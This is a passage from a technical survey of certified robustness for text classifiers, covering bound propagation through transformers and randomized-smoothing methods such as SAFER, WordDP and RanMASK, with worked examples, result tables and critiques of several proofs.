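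The result is a linear lower bound a·x + b on the margin, the correct label's score minus the other label's. If the vector x₀ of one word may move by a distance of up to ε in any direction, the bound is at least

a·x₀ + b − ε × (length of a).

The prediction is certified if this is positive, and a binary search finds the largest such ε.

There are two ways to compute the linear functions. A forward calculation expresses each number directly in terms of the input. A backward calculation starts from the number being bounded and works back one layer at a time, so positive and negative weights can cancel before it takes any limit. The backward calculation gives tighter bounds, but in attention it must track every pair of positions in the text. Shi and colleagues go forward through attention and backward through everything else. On reduced Yelp models, this took 26 seconds and gave an average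 radius of 0.946. A fully backward calculation took 140 seconds for 0.947, and a fully forward one took 12 seconds for 0.599.

The main experiments used transformers with one to three layers, trained from scratch on Yelp and SST. The table gives average radii when one word is altered, taken over ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words. The last column gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that flips the label. The true radius cannot exceed this distance.

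| Dataset and layers | Intervals | Linear bounds | Nearest word that flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST, 1 | 0.00027 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 | 0.00000038 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 0.0000000007 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Linear bounds are much tighter than interval bounds, but they also loosen with depth. On Yelp, the certified radius falls by a factor of nearly seven from one layer to three, while the distance to the nearest word that flips the prediction hardly changes. This suggests that the certified radius shrinks because the bounds loosen, not because the networks become less robust, although the true radius could be anywhere between the certified radius and that distance. When two words can be perturbed, the three-layer radii drop to 0.035 on Yelp and 0.083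 on SST, for sentences of at most 16 words.

These results also depend on a change to the network. As part of layer normalization, standard transformers repeatedly divide each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. The lower bound on that standard deviation can be close to zero, which makes the bounds on the result very loose. Shi and colleagues removed the division. For the one-layer Yelp model, this lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points and raised the certified radius from 0.1% to 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. Getting such certificates therefore requires training a slightly different transformer, because the method certifies almost nothing for the standard one.

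### Shared error terms

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, keep track of dependence in another way. Their method, DeepT, writes each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of error terms:

z = c + g_1·e_1 + g_2·e_2 + …, with every e between −1 and 1.

A number x between 0 and 1 can be written as 0.5 + 0.5e, where the error term e lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting x from itself cancels both the centre and the error term, leaving exactly 0. Different numbers in the network can share error terms, and the set of values they can take together is a zonotope. Zonotopes can be added, subtracted and scaled without losing precision. In a classical zonotope, each error term varies separately. DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues, also allows a limit on the total size of several error terms, such as when a word vector may move up to a fixed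 distance in any direction.

Multiplication is not exact for zonotopes, as *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes. Write the two factors as c + G and d + H, where G and H are sums of error terms. Their product is

c·d + c·H + d·G + G·H.

The first three parts already have the right form. The last contains products of error terms, and the usual remedy is to replace it with a new error term large enough to cover it. For the query x and the key 1 − x, the product is (0.5 + 0.5e)(0.5 − 0.5e) = 0.25 − 0.25e². Replacing −0.25e² with a new error term of size 0.25 gives the range [0, 0.5]. Intervals gave [0, 1], and the true range is [0, 0.25]. A rule that also uses the fact that a square is never negative recovers the true range.

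Curved functions, such as the exponential and the reciprocal in the softmax, get similar treatment. The calculation scales the zonotope to follow the curve and adds a new error term for the deviation. It also helps to write the share of word c as

1 / (sum over all words j of exp(s_j − s_c)),

because error terms that two scores have in common cancel in s_j − s_c before the exponential is applied. Every nonlinear step can add error terms, however, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) recommends removing some of them along the way to keep the calculation fast. Each removal gives up some of the precision that the shared terms provided.

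Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is faster than backward linear bounds but does not otherwise beat them. The results may differ because the comparison in eth-sri's *DeepT* code repository uses the mixed forward and backward calculation, and a fully backward one is tighter but much slower. The repository includes a six-layer example and lists a minimum of 11 GB of graphics card memory for the faster version of DeepT and 24 GB for the full set of experiments.

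Even with shared terms, zonotopes lose precision with depth. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) passes them through a tiny four-layer transformer one layer at a time, to certify findings about the network's inner workings rather than its labels. For a disturbance of 0.005, the share of certified cases fell to 12.5% at layer 2 and zero at layer 3. Replacing all the earlier layers with a single linear approximation restored the certificates. But the paper estimated the approximation error from 30 sampled points, which can miss the worst case, so the restored certificates are weaker than a proof.

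### From vectors to actual words

A certified radius in word-vector space covers a replacement word only if that word's vector lies inside the ball of that radius around the original word's vector. Hardly any points in the ball are the vectors of other words, and a small ball may contain none, so readers cannot tell from the radius alone which replacements are covered. Shi and colleagues do not report how many words fall within their radii. They do show that the radii reflect the classifier's behaviour, since the words with the smallest radii tend to carry the sentiment, such as "terrible" and "great", while those with the largest are mostly full stops and words like "the".

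Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, apply linear bounds to actual synonym swaps. In the linear lower bound on the margin, each position contributes its own term, a_i·φ(w_i), where φ(w_i) is the vector of the word at position i. For each position, one can look up the synonym that lowers this term most. If the attacker may change δ words, the bound falls by at most the sum of the δ largest drops. With a bound of 1.0 for the original text and possible drops of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, two swaps leave at least 0.1, so the prediction is certified, but three could lower the bound to −0.2, and the proof fails. Xu and colleagues compute this worst case with dynamic programming, one word at a time.

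This avoids the weakness of the boxes in the previous section, where a text with one replaceable word failed certification because of a corner that matched no permitted word. The linear function is evaluated only at the vectors of real words, so both versions of that text get their true score of 0.2 and the text is certified. The limit on the number of swaps also works for any network design, whereas the simplex from 2019 needs a linear first layer that mixes positions, and Xu and colleagues found that it was not useful for transformers.

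Their software derives linear bounds automatically from a network's code, much as standard software derives gradients, and these bounds can be used in training. They tested a one-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers on SST-2, using synonym lists made with Jia and colleagues' procedure. They cut texts to 32 tokens, the words or word pieces that a model processes. The rows for robustly trained models are averages over five runs.

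| Training | Proof method | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 swap | Certified, 3 swaps | Certified, 6 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | intervals | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Ordinary | linear bounds | 82.0% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Intervals | intervals | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
| Intervals with linear bounds | linear bounds | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |

For the ordinary transformer, the share of texts certified at six swaps ranges from almost none to over a third, depending on the proof method. After robust training, the methods differ by less than one point because the network has learned to keep its intervals narrow. The certified accuracy in the last row is the same for one swap as for six because the final stage of training uses plain intervals, which assume that every word may change at once. When Xu and colleagues kept the linear bounds throughout and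 trained for a single swap, certified accuracy was 77.0% for one swap and 73.9% for six, so training for one swap brought no benefit.

An ordinary LSTM of similar size reached 84.9% clean accuracy, but no method certified more than 0.6% of the texts, even for one swap. One attention layer is evidently easier to bound than up to 32 recurrent steps.

Bonaert and colleagues certified transformers on longer texts in which every word may be replaced by a synonym. They report a high success rate on texts where testing every combination of synonyms would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification.

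### How large a transformer can be verified

Recent gains have come from the rule for products. The upper plane that Shi and colleagues chose has a twin with the same average gap,

p·r ≤ l_r·p + u_p·r − u_p·l_r,

and any weighted average of the two is also valid. For the query x and the key 1 − x, one plane gives the limit x and the other 1 − x. Each can be as large as 1. Their equal mixture is 0.5 for every x, so the upper limit is halved although the average gap is the same. The best mixture depends on the text and on the rest of the network.

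Huang, Wei and colleagues tune the weight of each mixture to raise the lower bound on the margin, and could verify 85% of the cases that defeated existing methods. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) also tunes these weights. In 1,400 tests on ten models, it found little gain for one-layer models, but radii up to 3.6 times as large as before for six-layer models. Because every mixture is a correct bound, the proof is valid whenever the tuning stops.

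The models in these tests are among the largest text transformers with deterministic certificates. One design has six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. The other is TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and about 14.5 million parameters. The radii for TinyBERT grew by a factor of up to about 2.7. By comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, an open language model from 2024, has 126 layers and roughly 28,000 times as many parameters as TinyBERT. Methods that always settle whether a harmful alteration exists can handle only smaller models, and Huang, Wei and colleagues consider them unable to handle even BERT.

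The tasks also differ. Liu and colleagues certify a choice between two labels against small changes to one word's vector. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and each choice becomes part of the next input. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) also points out that balls around word vectors can represent only substitutions, so certificates based on them don't cover inserted or deleted words.

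## SAFER: smoothing over random synonyms

Interval and linear bounds track the effects of changes to a text through a network's layers, and neither gives useful certificates for a full-size BERT. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) instead uses randomized smoothing, with copies of the text in which random synonyms replace the words. The method needs only the network's predictions, so it works for BERT and for networks that read characters or subwords.

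### The attacker's synonyms and the defender's replacements

SAFER needs two sets for every word x. One is the synonym set S(x), which contains x and every word the attacker may substitute for it. Ye and colleagues count two words as synonyms if their counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, meaning they point in similar directions. This relation is symmetric, so an operator certifying a received text can use the same sets to look up which words the attacker may have replaced.

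SAFER makes random copies of a text by replacing each word x with a random member of its replacement set P(x), with all members equally likely. To build P(x), it follows chains of synonyms from x as far as they lead. If the resulting group has no more than K words, P(x) is the whole group. Otherwise, P(x) consists of the K members most similar to x. The main experiments use K = 100. A word whose set has 100 members stays unchanged in only one copy in a hundred, so the base classifier almost never receives the original sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore also trained the classifier on randomly altered texts. With BERT, they adjusted only the top layer.

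The replacement sets of a word and its synonym have to overlap, because the proof depends on copies that could have come from either text. If "film" and "movie" had no replacements in common, no copy of the original text could also be a copy of the altered one, so the vote on the original would put no limit on the vote on the altered text. Swapping the two words has no effect on the vote if they share the same 100 replacements. Synonym sets alone are usually too small and too different from each other to overlap much, so P(x) also includes words further along the chains.

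All words in a small group share one replacement set, so SAFER in effect merges them into a single symbol. Jia and colleagues had rejected merging for the whole vocabulary because it would have put "good" and "bad" together. The cap K prevents this by giving distant words in a large group different replacement sets, so the classifier can still tell them apart. It also leaves close neighbours in a large group with replacement sets that overlap only in part.

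### How far the scores can move

Let X be the original text and X′ an altered one. Every combination of replacements for X is equally likely. To find the share of these combinations that X′ could also produce, we take the fraction of each changed word's original replacement set that is also in the new word's set, and multiply these fractions together. A word and its synonym belong to the same group, so their replacement sets have the same size, and each shared combination is equally likely under both texts. No label's score can therefore change by more than one minus this product, by the general overlap argument.

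The attacker will look for the smallest product. For each word, define the worst overlap with any synonym:

q(x) = the smallest value of |P(x) ∩ P(x′)| / |P(x)| over all x′ in S(x).

If the attacker may change R words, the worst case changes the R words with the smallest q:

D = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R.

The prediction is certified if the top label leads the runner-up by more than 2D. Sorting the words by q is enough to find the worst case.

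Suppose a text has two changeable words with worst overlaps of 0.95 and 0.90. Their product is 0.855, so D = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145. If the two labels score 0.70 and 0.30, the lead of 0.40 exceeds 2D = 0.29, so SAFER certifies the prediction. In the worst case, the scores become 0.555 and 0.445. With three changeable words at 0.90 each, the product is 0.729 and D = 0.271. The same lead of 0.40 is now too small, because certification requires more than 2D = 0.542 and the scores could move to 0.429 and 0.571.

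The product shrinks quickly in long texts. Even a unanimous vote allows only six swaps if each swapped word's overlap is 0.90, and 68 if it is 0.99. Ye and colleagues let the attacker swap every word of film reviews averaging about 200 words. Certifying such reviews can only work if most words have a worst overlap of exactly 1, either because they have no synonyms or because their group is small enough to fit entirely within P(x).

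Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter limits can be derived from the scores of the top two labels on X alone. For any such pair of scores, they construct a classifier that has these scores on X and reaches the limits on the worst altered text. In the example with two words, 14.5% of the copies of X cannot come from X′, and 14.5% of the copies of X′ cannot come from X. The constructed classifier gives the top label to every copy that can come only from X and the runner-up to every copy that can come only from X′. It divides the shared copies so that the two labels score 0.70 and 0.30 on X, which makes their scores on X′ exactly 0.555 and 0.445. A trained network is unlikely to behave this way, but ruling this out requires further information about the network.

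In practice the scores are estimates from 5,000 copies, at an error rate of 1%. Ye and colleagues allow for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of random draws strays from its true value. From the observed lead they subtract

2 × √((ln(1/a) + ln C) / 2n),

where a is the error rate, C the number of labels and n the number of copies. For two labels this comes to 0.046. The text with two changeable words therefore needs an observed lead of at least 0.336, and 0.40 still passes.

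### Certified accuracy when every word may change

Ye and colleagues compared SAFER with the two interval methods from 2019 on 1,250 IMDB reviews and 6,500 Amazon product reviews. The attacker could replace every word in a review at once.

| Method | Network | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training, Huang and colleagues | CNN | 78.74% | 12.36% |
| Interval training, Jia and colleagues | CNN | 79.74% | 14.00% |
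| SAFER | CNN | 81.16% | 24.92% |
| SAFER | character-level CNN | 82.03% | |
| SAFER | BERT | 87.35% | |

With the same kind of network, SAFER's advantage on IMDB is 1.4 points, or about 18 reviews, and another sample of reviews could easily have reversed it. The interval certificates also have no sampling error, unlike SAFER's. SAFER gains more from being able to use BERT. An undefended BERT classified 91% of unaltered reviews correctly but only 20.1% under TextFooler, an attack that finds the words with the most influence on the prediction and replaces them with similar ones. With SAFER, no attack that keeps to the synonym table can push accuracy below 87.35%, apart from sampling error. SAFER requires 5,000 runs of BERT per review.

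The Amazon result is weaker than it looks. The reviews have five possible labels, so a baseline that always predicts the most common label is right at least 20% of the time, and no attack can change its prediction. SAFER beats this baseline by at most five percentage points, and both interval methods do worse than the baseline.

The size of the replacement sets matters a great deal. Ye and colleagues varied K for the CNN on IMDB:

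| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

Larger sets overlap more, so a larger share of the correct predictions gets a certificate. From K = 20 to K = 100, certified accuracy rises by 15.6 points, while clean accuracy falls by only 0.4. Above K = 100, the replacements differ so much from the original words that the classifier can no longer recover the meaning of the review. If any word could replace any other, every overlap would be 1, but *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such noise would typically destroy the meaning of a sentence.

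The best K depends on the set-up. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) reran SAFER with BERT on 500 IMDB reviews and got certified accuracy of 86.4% at K = 50, 82.8% at K = 100 and 75.8% at K = 250. They also object that SAFER is as likely to pick a distant synonym as a close one. When they made close synonyms more likely, certified accuracy rose to 89.6%, 83.6% and 78.8%. However, their certificate limits the combined rank of the attacker's replacements in the lists of nearest synonyms, so the two sets of figures cover different perturbation sets.

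*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* avoids the discreteness of words by encoding the text as a vector and adding Gaussian noise to it. The guarantee then holds within a distance in the encoder's space, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this gives no radius in words. They also tested SAFER and the Gaussian method on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an undefended BERT. SAFER certified the correct label for 83.8% of the reviews, and the Gaussian method did so for 25.6%.

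Smoothing only requires querying a model, so it can also be used on models whose internals are secret. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied random synonym replacement to ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 copies per text. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The method then replaces some of these with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning differs too much from that of the largest cluster. The average certified radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems.

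The proof of these radii makes the doubtful assumption that once the method has replaced a word, the copy no longer depends on what that word was. This would be true if the method replaced words with blanks, but it replaces them with synonyms, so the original word and the attacker's word can lead to different copies. SAFER's overlap q accounts for this difference, but CluCERT's bound has no corresponding term. Unless a word and its alteration always have the same replacements, the radii are estimates and not proven limits.

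### WordDP: a certificate from differential privacy

SAFER limits how much a score can rise or fall, while *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) limits the factor by which it can change. Differential privacy comes from data protection, where a randomised calculation on a database is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. The paper's method, WordDP, treats the text as the database and its words as the records, and counts two texts as neighbours if they differ by at most L synonym swaps.

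If every label's expected score can change by at most a factor of e^ε, an attack can at worst divide the top score p_A by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's score p_B by e^ε. The prediction is stable if

p_A > e^(2ε) × p_B.

At ε = 0.5 the top score must be 2.7 times the runner-up's, which means above 0.73 when there are two labels. That threshold rises to 0.88 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 1.5. This fits the IMDB experiments, where the share of certified reviews approached zero at an ε of about 1.5. A small ε makes certification easier, but the noise then depends less on the original prediction, which can reduce accuracy.

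To produce the noise, WordDP uses the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for choosing at random from a list. It picks a candidate text z with probability proportional to

exp(ε × u(z) / 2s), where u(z) = exp(−|f(z) − f(X)|) and s = 1 − 1/e.

Here f gives the model's label scores, the bars stand for the total difference between them, and s is the most u can vary. Candidates that the model scores much like X therefore get higher probabilities. Computing these probabilities exactly would require running the model on every possible combination of swaps. WordDP instead draws n candidates uniformly and weights their scores by the expression above, so it runs the model only n + 1 times.

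The argument has a gap when L is smaller than the number of replaceable words. The exponential mechanism guarantees the factor e^ε only if both inputs share one list of candidates. WordDP's candidates are the texts within L swaps of the input, so changing the input changes the list. A text that is L + 1 swaps from X may be only L swaps from X′. Its probability is then zero for X but positive for X′, and no finite factor can bound that increase. The lists are the same if the attacker may swap every word and all the synonyms of a word share one set, but the experiments include limits of 20 and 40 words.

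The experiments used a one-layer LSTM and an attack called PWWS, which replaces words with synonyms from the WordNet dictionary and names with similar names. Wang, Tang and colleagues measured how often the model correctly classified the attacked versions of texts whose originals had a certificate.

| | IMDB: attacked texts correct | IMDB: seconds per text | AG News: attacked texts correct | AG News: seconds per text |
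|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 72.7% | 230.35 | 64.7% | 96.68 |
| WordDP | 97.2% | 6.25 | 71.9% | 3.21 |

These percentages exclude every text without a certificate, so they are not certified accuracies, and the WordDP percentages are its best results over several settings. We also can't learn much about the two methods from the difference in speed. Wang, Tang and colleagues attribute SAFER's long running time to computing intersections of synonym sets for each text, but q(x) depends only on the word x, so one could compute it once for the whole vocabulary and look it up afterwards.

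A correct, certified label should survive any attack that stays inside the perturbation set, but both methods misclassified more than a quarter of the attacked AG News texts. Some of these texts may have been misclassified even before the attack, and WordDP's proof has the gap described above. For SAFER, the most likely main cause is that PWWS used words missing from SAFER's synonym table.

### When the attacker uses a different synonym table

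SAFER's guarantee assumes that the defender knows S(x). Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, call this unrealistic because nobody can make an attacker stick to a given synonym table. TextFooler considers up to 50 synonyms for a word, BERT-Attack uses BERT to propose replacements that fit the context, and other attacks misspell words. If an attacker swaps in a word from outside the group, its replacement set may have no words in common with the original word's set. The overlap is then zero, D is 1, and that single swap is enough to void the certificate. Ye and colleagues themselves describe attacks that use words outside the list as an open problem.

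*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested how much this matters in practice by giving the attackers and SAFER different synonym tables. The attackers' table was built from counter-fitted vectors and SAFER's from ordinary ones. About 70% of the words in SAFER's table also appeared in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' table included 73% of SAFER's synonyms. The attackers could change up to 10% of the words in an IMDB review and 30% in an AG News item. All the models are versions of BERT. TextBugger is another attack, and the last row of results is for SAFER using the attackers' table.

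| Dataset and defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, none | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| IMDB, SAFER | 91.5% | 39.5% | 40.0% | 38.5% |
| AG News, none | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| AG News, SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
| AG News, SAFER with the attackers' table | 93.8% | 46.6% | 55.4% | |

Knowing the table adds about 14 or 15 points on AG News. SAFER still helps without it, but 39.5% on IMDB is far below the 87.35% that Ye and colleagues certified. The gap also exists because Li and colleagues replaced SAFER's majority vote with an average of the network's raw scores, taken over 100 copies on AG News and just 16 on IMDB. The certificate does not apply to such averages.

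With voting, SAFER kept 78.6% accuracy on AG News under TextFooler. TextFooler tries a swap and checks whether the top label's score drops. SAFER's votes are nearly unanimous, so most single swaps leave the count unchanged and the attack gets stuck. The synonym guarantee doesn't explain this result. Zeng and colleagues found that SAFER with voting also kept 78.4% under DeepWordBug, whose misspellings fall outside any synonym table. When they averaged raw scores instead, accuracy under the same attack was 31.9%. An attack with a search suited to votes, or one that changes several words at a time, could probably lower SAFER's accuracy much further.

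Results under the same attack can therefore differ widely. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (2021) adapted Ye and colleagues' code and measured 88.1% accuracy for BERT with SAFER on IMDB under TextFooler, more than twice Li and colleagues' figure. On MR, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, accuracy under attack was only 55.4%. SAFER also lowered clean accuracy on MR from 86.2% to 79.0%, presumably because a short sentence has few other words to offset a bad replacement.

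None of these attacks contradicts the certificate, which covers only the majority vote and the swaps in the table. But an operator can rarely know which words an attacker will use. Zeng and colleagues do without the table by masking words instead of replacing them, but they must assume a limit on how many words the attacker changes.

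## RanMASK: smoothing by masking words at random

SAFER's guarantee depends on knowing the attacker's synonym table. RanMASK, developed by Zeng and colleagues, removes this need by replacing random words with a mask symbol. Once a word is hidden, the masked copy of the text is the same whether the word was the original, a synonym, a misspelling or something unrelated. The method adapts a defence for images that hides random pixels.

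RanMASK keeps k randomly chosen words of an h-word text and replaces the rest with the mask symbol. It classifies many copies masked this way and returns the most frequent label. The base classifier is usually RoBERTa, which learned to predict masked words during pretraining. Zeng and colleagues trained it further on masked texts. The perturbation set contains every text an attacker can make by replacing at most d words, at any positions, with any other words.

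### The chance that a changed word stays visible

There are C(h, k) ways to choose k positions out of h, all equally likely. If the attacker has changed d words, C(h − d, k) of these choices avoid all the changed positions, and for those choices the original and the altered text give the same copy. The remaining share is the chance that at least one changed word stays visible:

D = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

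This is the D of the general overlap argument, so the top label is safe if its score exceeds 1/2 + D.

Take a text of 20 words with two words kept. There are 190 possible copies.

| Words changed | Copies showing no changed word | D | Score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | 0.695 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | 0.784 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | 0.868 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
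| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | none suffices |

With six changes, the attacker can influence more than half of the copies, so even a unanimous vote on the original text cannot guarantee that the prediction will hold. Hiding each word independently with 90% probability gives slightly smaller values of D, but the difference is negligible for long texts.

The same limit rules out low masking rates. If RanMASK keeps half of the words or more, a single changed word is visible in at least half of the copies, so no certificate is possible.

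### The extra factor

The rule above assumes that every copy showing a changed word voted for the top label A before the attack and votes against it afterwards. Some of those copies may have voted for another label all along, and the attacker gains nothing from them. Zeng and colleagues therefore prove a tighter bound,

p(A | x) − p(A | x′) ≤ β × D,

where β is the share of votes for A among the copies of x that show at least one of the changed positions. The proof is short. Copies that show no changed position contribute equally to both scores, so the score can fall by at most the probability of the copies that voted for A and show a changed position, which is β × D.

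The theorem is correct, but β depends on which positions the attacker picks. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging it over 200 random sets of positions. They found that this average is almost identical to the score p(A | x) and then used the score instead.

That finding was inevitable, because every masked copy has the same chance D of showing at least one of d randomly chosen positions, so the average of β over all choices of positions equals p(A | x) exactly. But an attacker does not choose positions at random. In a film review, the classifier probably labels almost every copy that shows "terrible" as negative, so β for that word is close to 1, and an attacker would change that word.

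The estimate can produce a false certificate. Suppose A wins 175 of the 190 copies of the 20-word text, a score of 0.921. With β = 0.921 and five changes, the guaranteed score is 0.921 − 0.921 × 0.447 = 0.509, which is above 0.5, so the text is certified. But suppose also that the 15 votes against A all come from copies that show none of five particular words. The attacker changes those five words and flips the votes of all 85 copies that show any of them. A keeps 90 of the 190 votes and loses.

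A strict certificate must either use an upper limit on β over all sets of d positions or set β to 1. For five words out of 20, there are 15,504 such sets. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* that the original method for images sets β to 1. This often certifies one fewer word change than using the estimated β. For an AG News item of 43 words with four words kept, a score of 0.80 certifies four changes with the estimated β and three with β set to 1. The two rules give the same result when the vote is unanimous.

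### Masking rates and certified radii

Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts from each of two datasets, using 1,000 copies of each text to predict its label and 5,000 to bound the score. They allowed a 5% error rate, so up to 50 false certificates in 1,000 would be within tolerance even under the strict rule. They summarise each dataset by the median certified radius, counting misclassified texts as failures, so at least half of all texts are correct and certified at that radius. Their main result is a median of five words on AG News and two on SST-2.

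The last column below gives the largest radius that a unanimous vote could prove for a 43-word AG News text and a 20-word SST-2 text.

| Dataset and share of words masked | Clean accuracy | Reported median radius | Largest provable radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| AG News, 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| AG News, 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| AG News, 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| AG News, 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
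| AG News, 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 |
| SST-2, 30% | 92.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SST-2, 70% | 83.3% | 2 | 1 |
| SST-2, 80% | 81.4% | 2 | 2 |
| SST-2, 90% | 49.6% | none | 5 |

In six of the ten rows, the reported median is larger than any vote could prove, whatever the value of β. The likely cause is a counting error in the certification procedure. It starts at zero changes, adds one each time the text passes the test, and returns the first number that fails, so the reported radii appear to be one too high. If so, the medians should be four words on AG News and one on SST-2.

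Independent results from Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) support this reading. In *CERT-ED*, they tested RanMASK on AG News with the same type of base classifier and found median radii of 2, 4 and 4 at masking rates of 80%, 90% and 95%, each below the figure from Zeng and colleagues. Clean accuracy at 90% masking was 92.4%.

Masking more words allows larger certified radii until too few words remain to classify the text. A classifier can still identify a news item's topic under heavy masking because many words in the item point to it. The sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one word, such as "love", which a masking rate above 50% hides in most copies. At a 90% masking rate, accuracy on SST-2 is no better than guessing.

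Huang and colleagues' runs on longer texts show the same contrast. With 90% of the words masked, the median radius was six words for both spam detection (97.7% clean accuracy) and LUN, a set of news articles sorted by reliability (97.9%). Six is the maximum possible at this masking rate, however long the text. At 95%, the medians rose to 11 and 10 words, and clean accuracy fell by only about two points. Randomly deleting words gave similar radii on these datasets. On IMDB reviews, which are about as long as the spam emails, the median was only two words at 90%, and accuracy fell to 50% at 95%.

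A misspelled word counts as one changed word, so these certificates also cover typing errors that stay within a word. They do not cover deleted words. Zeng and colleagues suggest handling insertions by adding a blank to the original wherever the attacker inserted a word. The guarantee then applies to the text with blanks added, which may get a different label from the original.

### Accuracy under attack

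Zeng and colleagues also attacked RanMASK with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, using 100 masked copies for each vote. The clean accuracy in the table comes from the TextFooler runs.

| Dataset and defence | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, none | 93.9% | 15.8% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| AG News, 90% masked | 91.2% | 55.1% | 41.1% | 57.5% |
| SST-2, none | 94.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 17.0% |
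| SST-2, 30% masked | 92.7% | 12.9% | 11.4% | 27.5% |
| SST-2, 30% masked by likelihood | 90.6% | 23.4% | 22.8% | 41.7% |
| IMDB, none | 91.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 48.5% |
| IMDB, 30% masked | 93.0% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| SNLI, none | 91.0% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| SNLI, 15% masked | 87.0% | 21.5% | 5.8% | 23.0% |

On AG News, RanMASK did better against all three attacks than training on adversarially altered texts, which was the best competing defence against two of them. Only the AG News results come from a model with certificates. On the other datasets, the masking rates were 15% and 30%, so a changed word stays visible in at least 70% of the copies and the gains come with no guarantee.

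"Masked by likelihood" means that RanMASK hides a word more often when a language model rates it as a poor fit. Attackers tend to insert words that fit poorly, so this nearly doubles accuracy under two of the attacks on SST-2. But the theorem no longer applies, because changing a word now changes the chances of masking it and its neighbours.

The stalling effect that protected SAFER's votes can also make RanMASK look more robust than it is. With BERT as the base classifier and only 5% of the words masked, accuracy on AG News under TextFooler was 68.6% with voting and 13.2% when Zeng and colleagues averaged the network's raw scores. With 90% masked, the figures were 51.9% and 47.3%. The lighter masking has a certified radius of zero and fails once the attacker can see small changes in the scores, yet it looks like the better defence when judged by votes alone. Zeng and colleagues recommend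 averaging scores to test whether a defence works.

### Letting a language model fill the gaps

RanMASK depends on training the base classifier on masked text, because a model without this training performs poorly on such text. Training a large language model this way takes a lot of compute, and it is impossible for anyone who can only query the model. Zhang and colleagues avoid this training with self-denoising, in which the model first replaces each mask with a suitable word and then classifies the completed text.

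The masking proof still holds when a model fills the gaps, because that model receives only the masked copy. Two texts that give the same masked copy also give the same completion, or the same distribution of completions if the model's output is random. The filling step can therefore count as part of the base classifier, and the proof holds for any base classifier. The estimated factor β remains a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues reused RanMASK's certification procedure.

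At high masking rates, the model has too little context and tends to generate a different text, so Zhang and colleagues delete the mask symbols and classify the remaining words. This step also depends only on the masked copy.

They tested the method on Alpaca, an instruction-following model from 2023, without any extra training. With up to 5% of the words changed, they report certified accuracy 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These are probably relative increases, like the other percentages in the paper. The results come from 100 test texts per dataset, with 500 copies of each.

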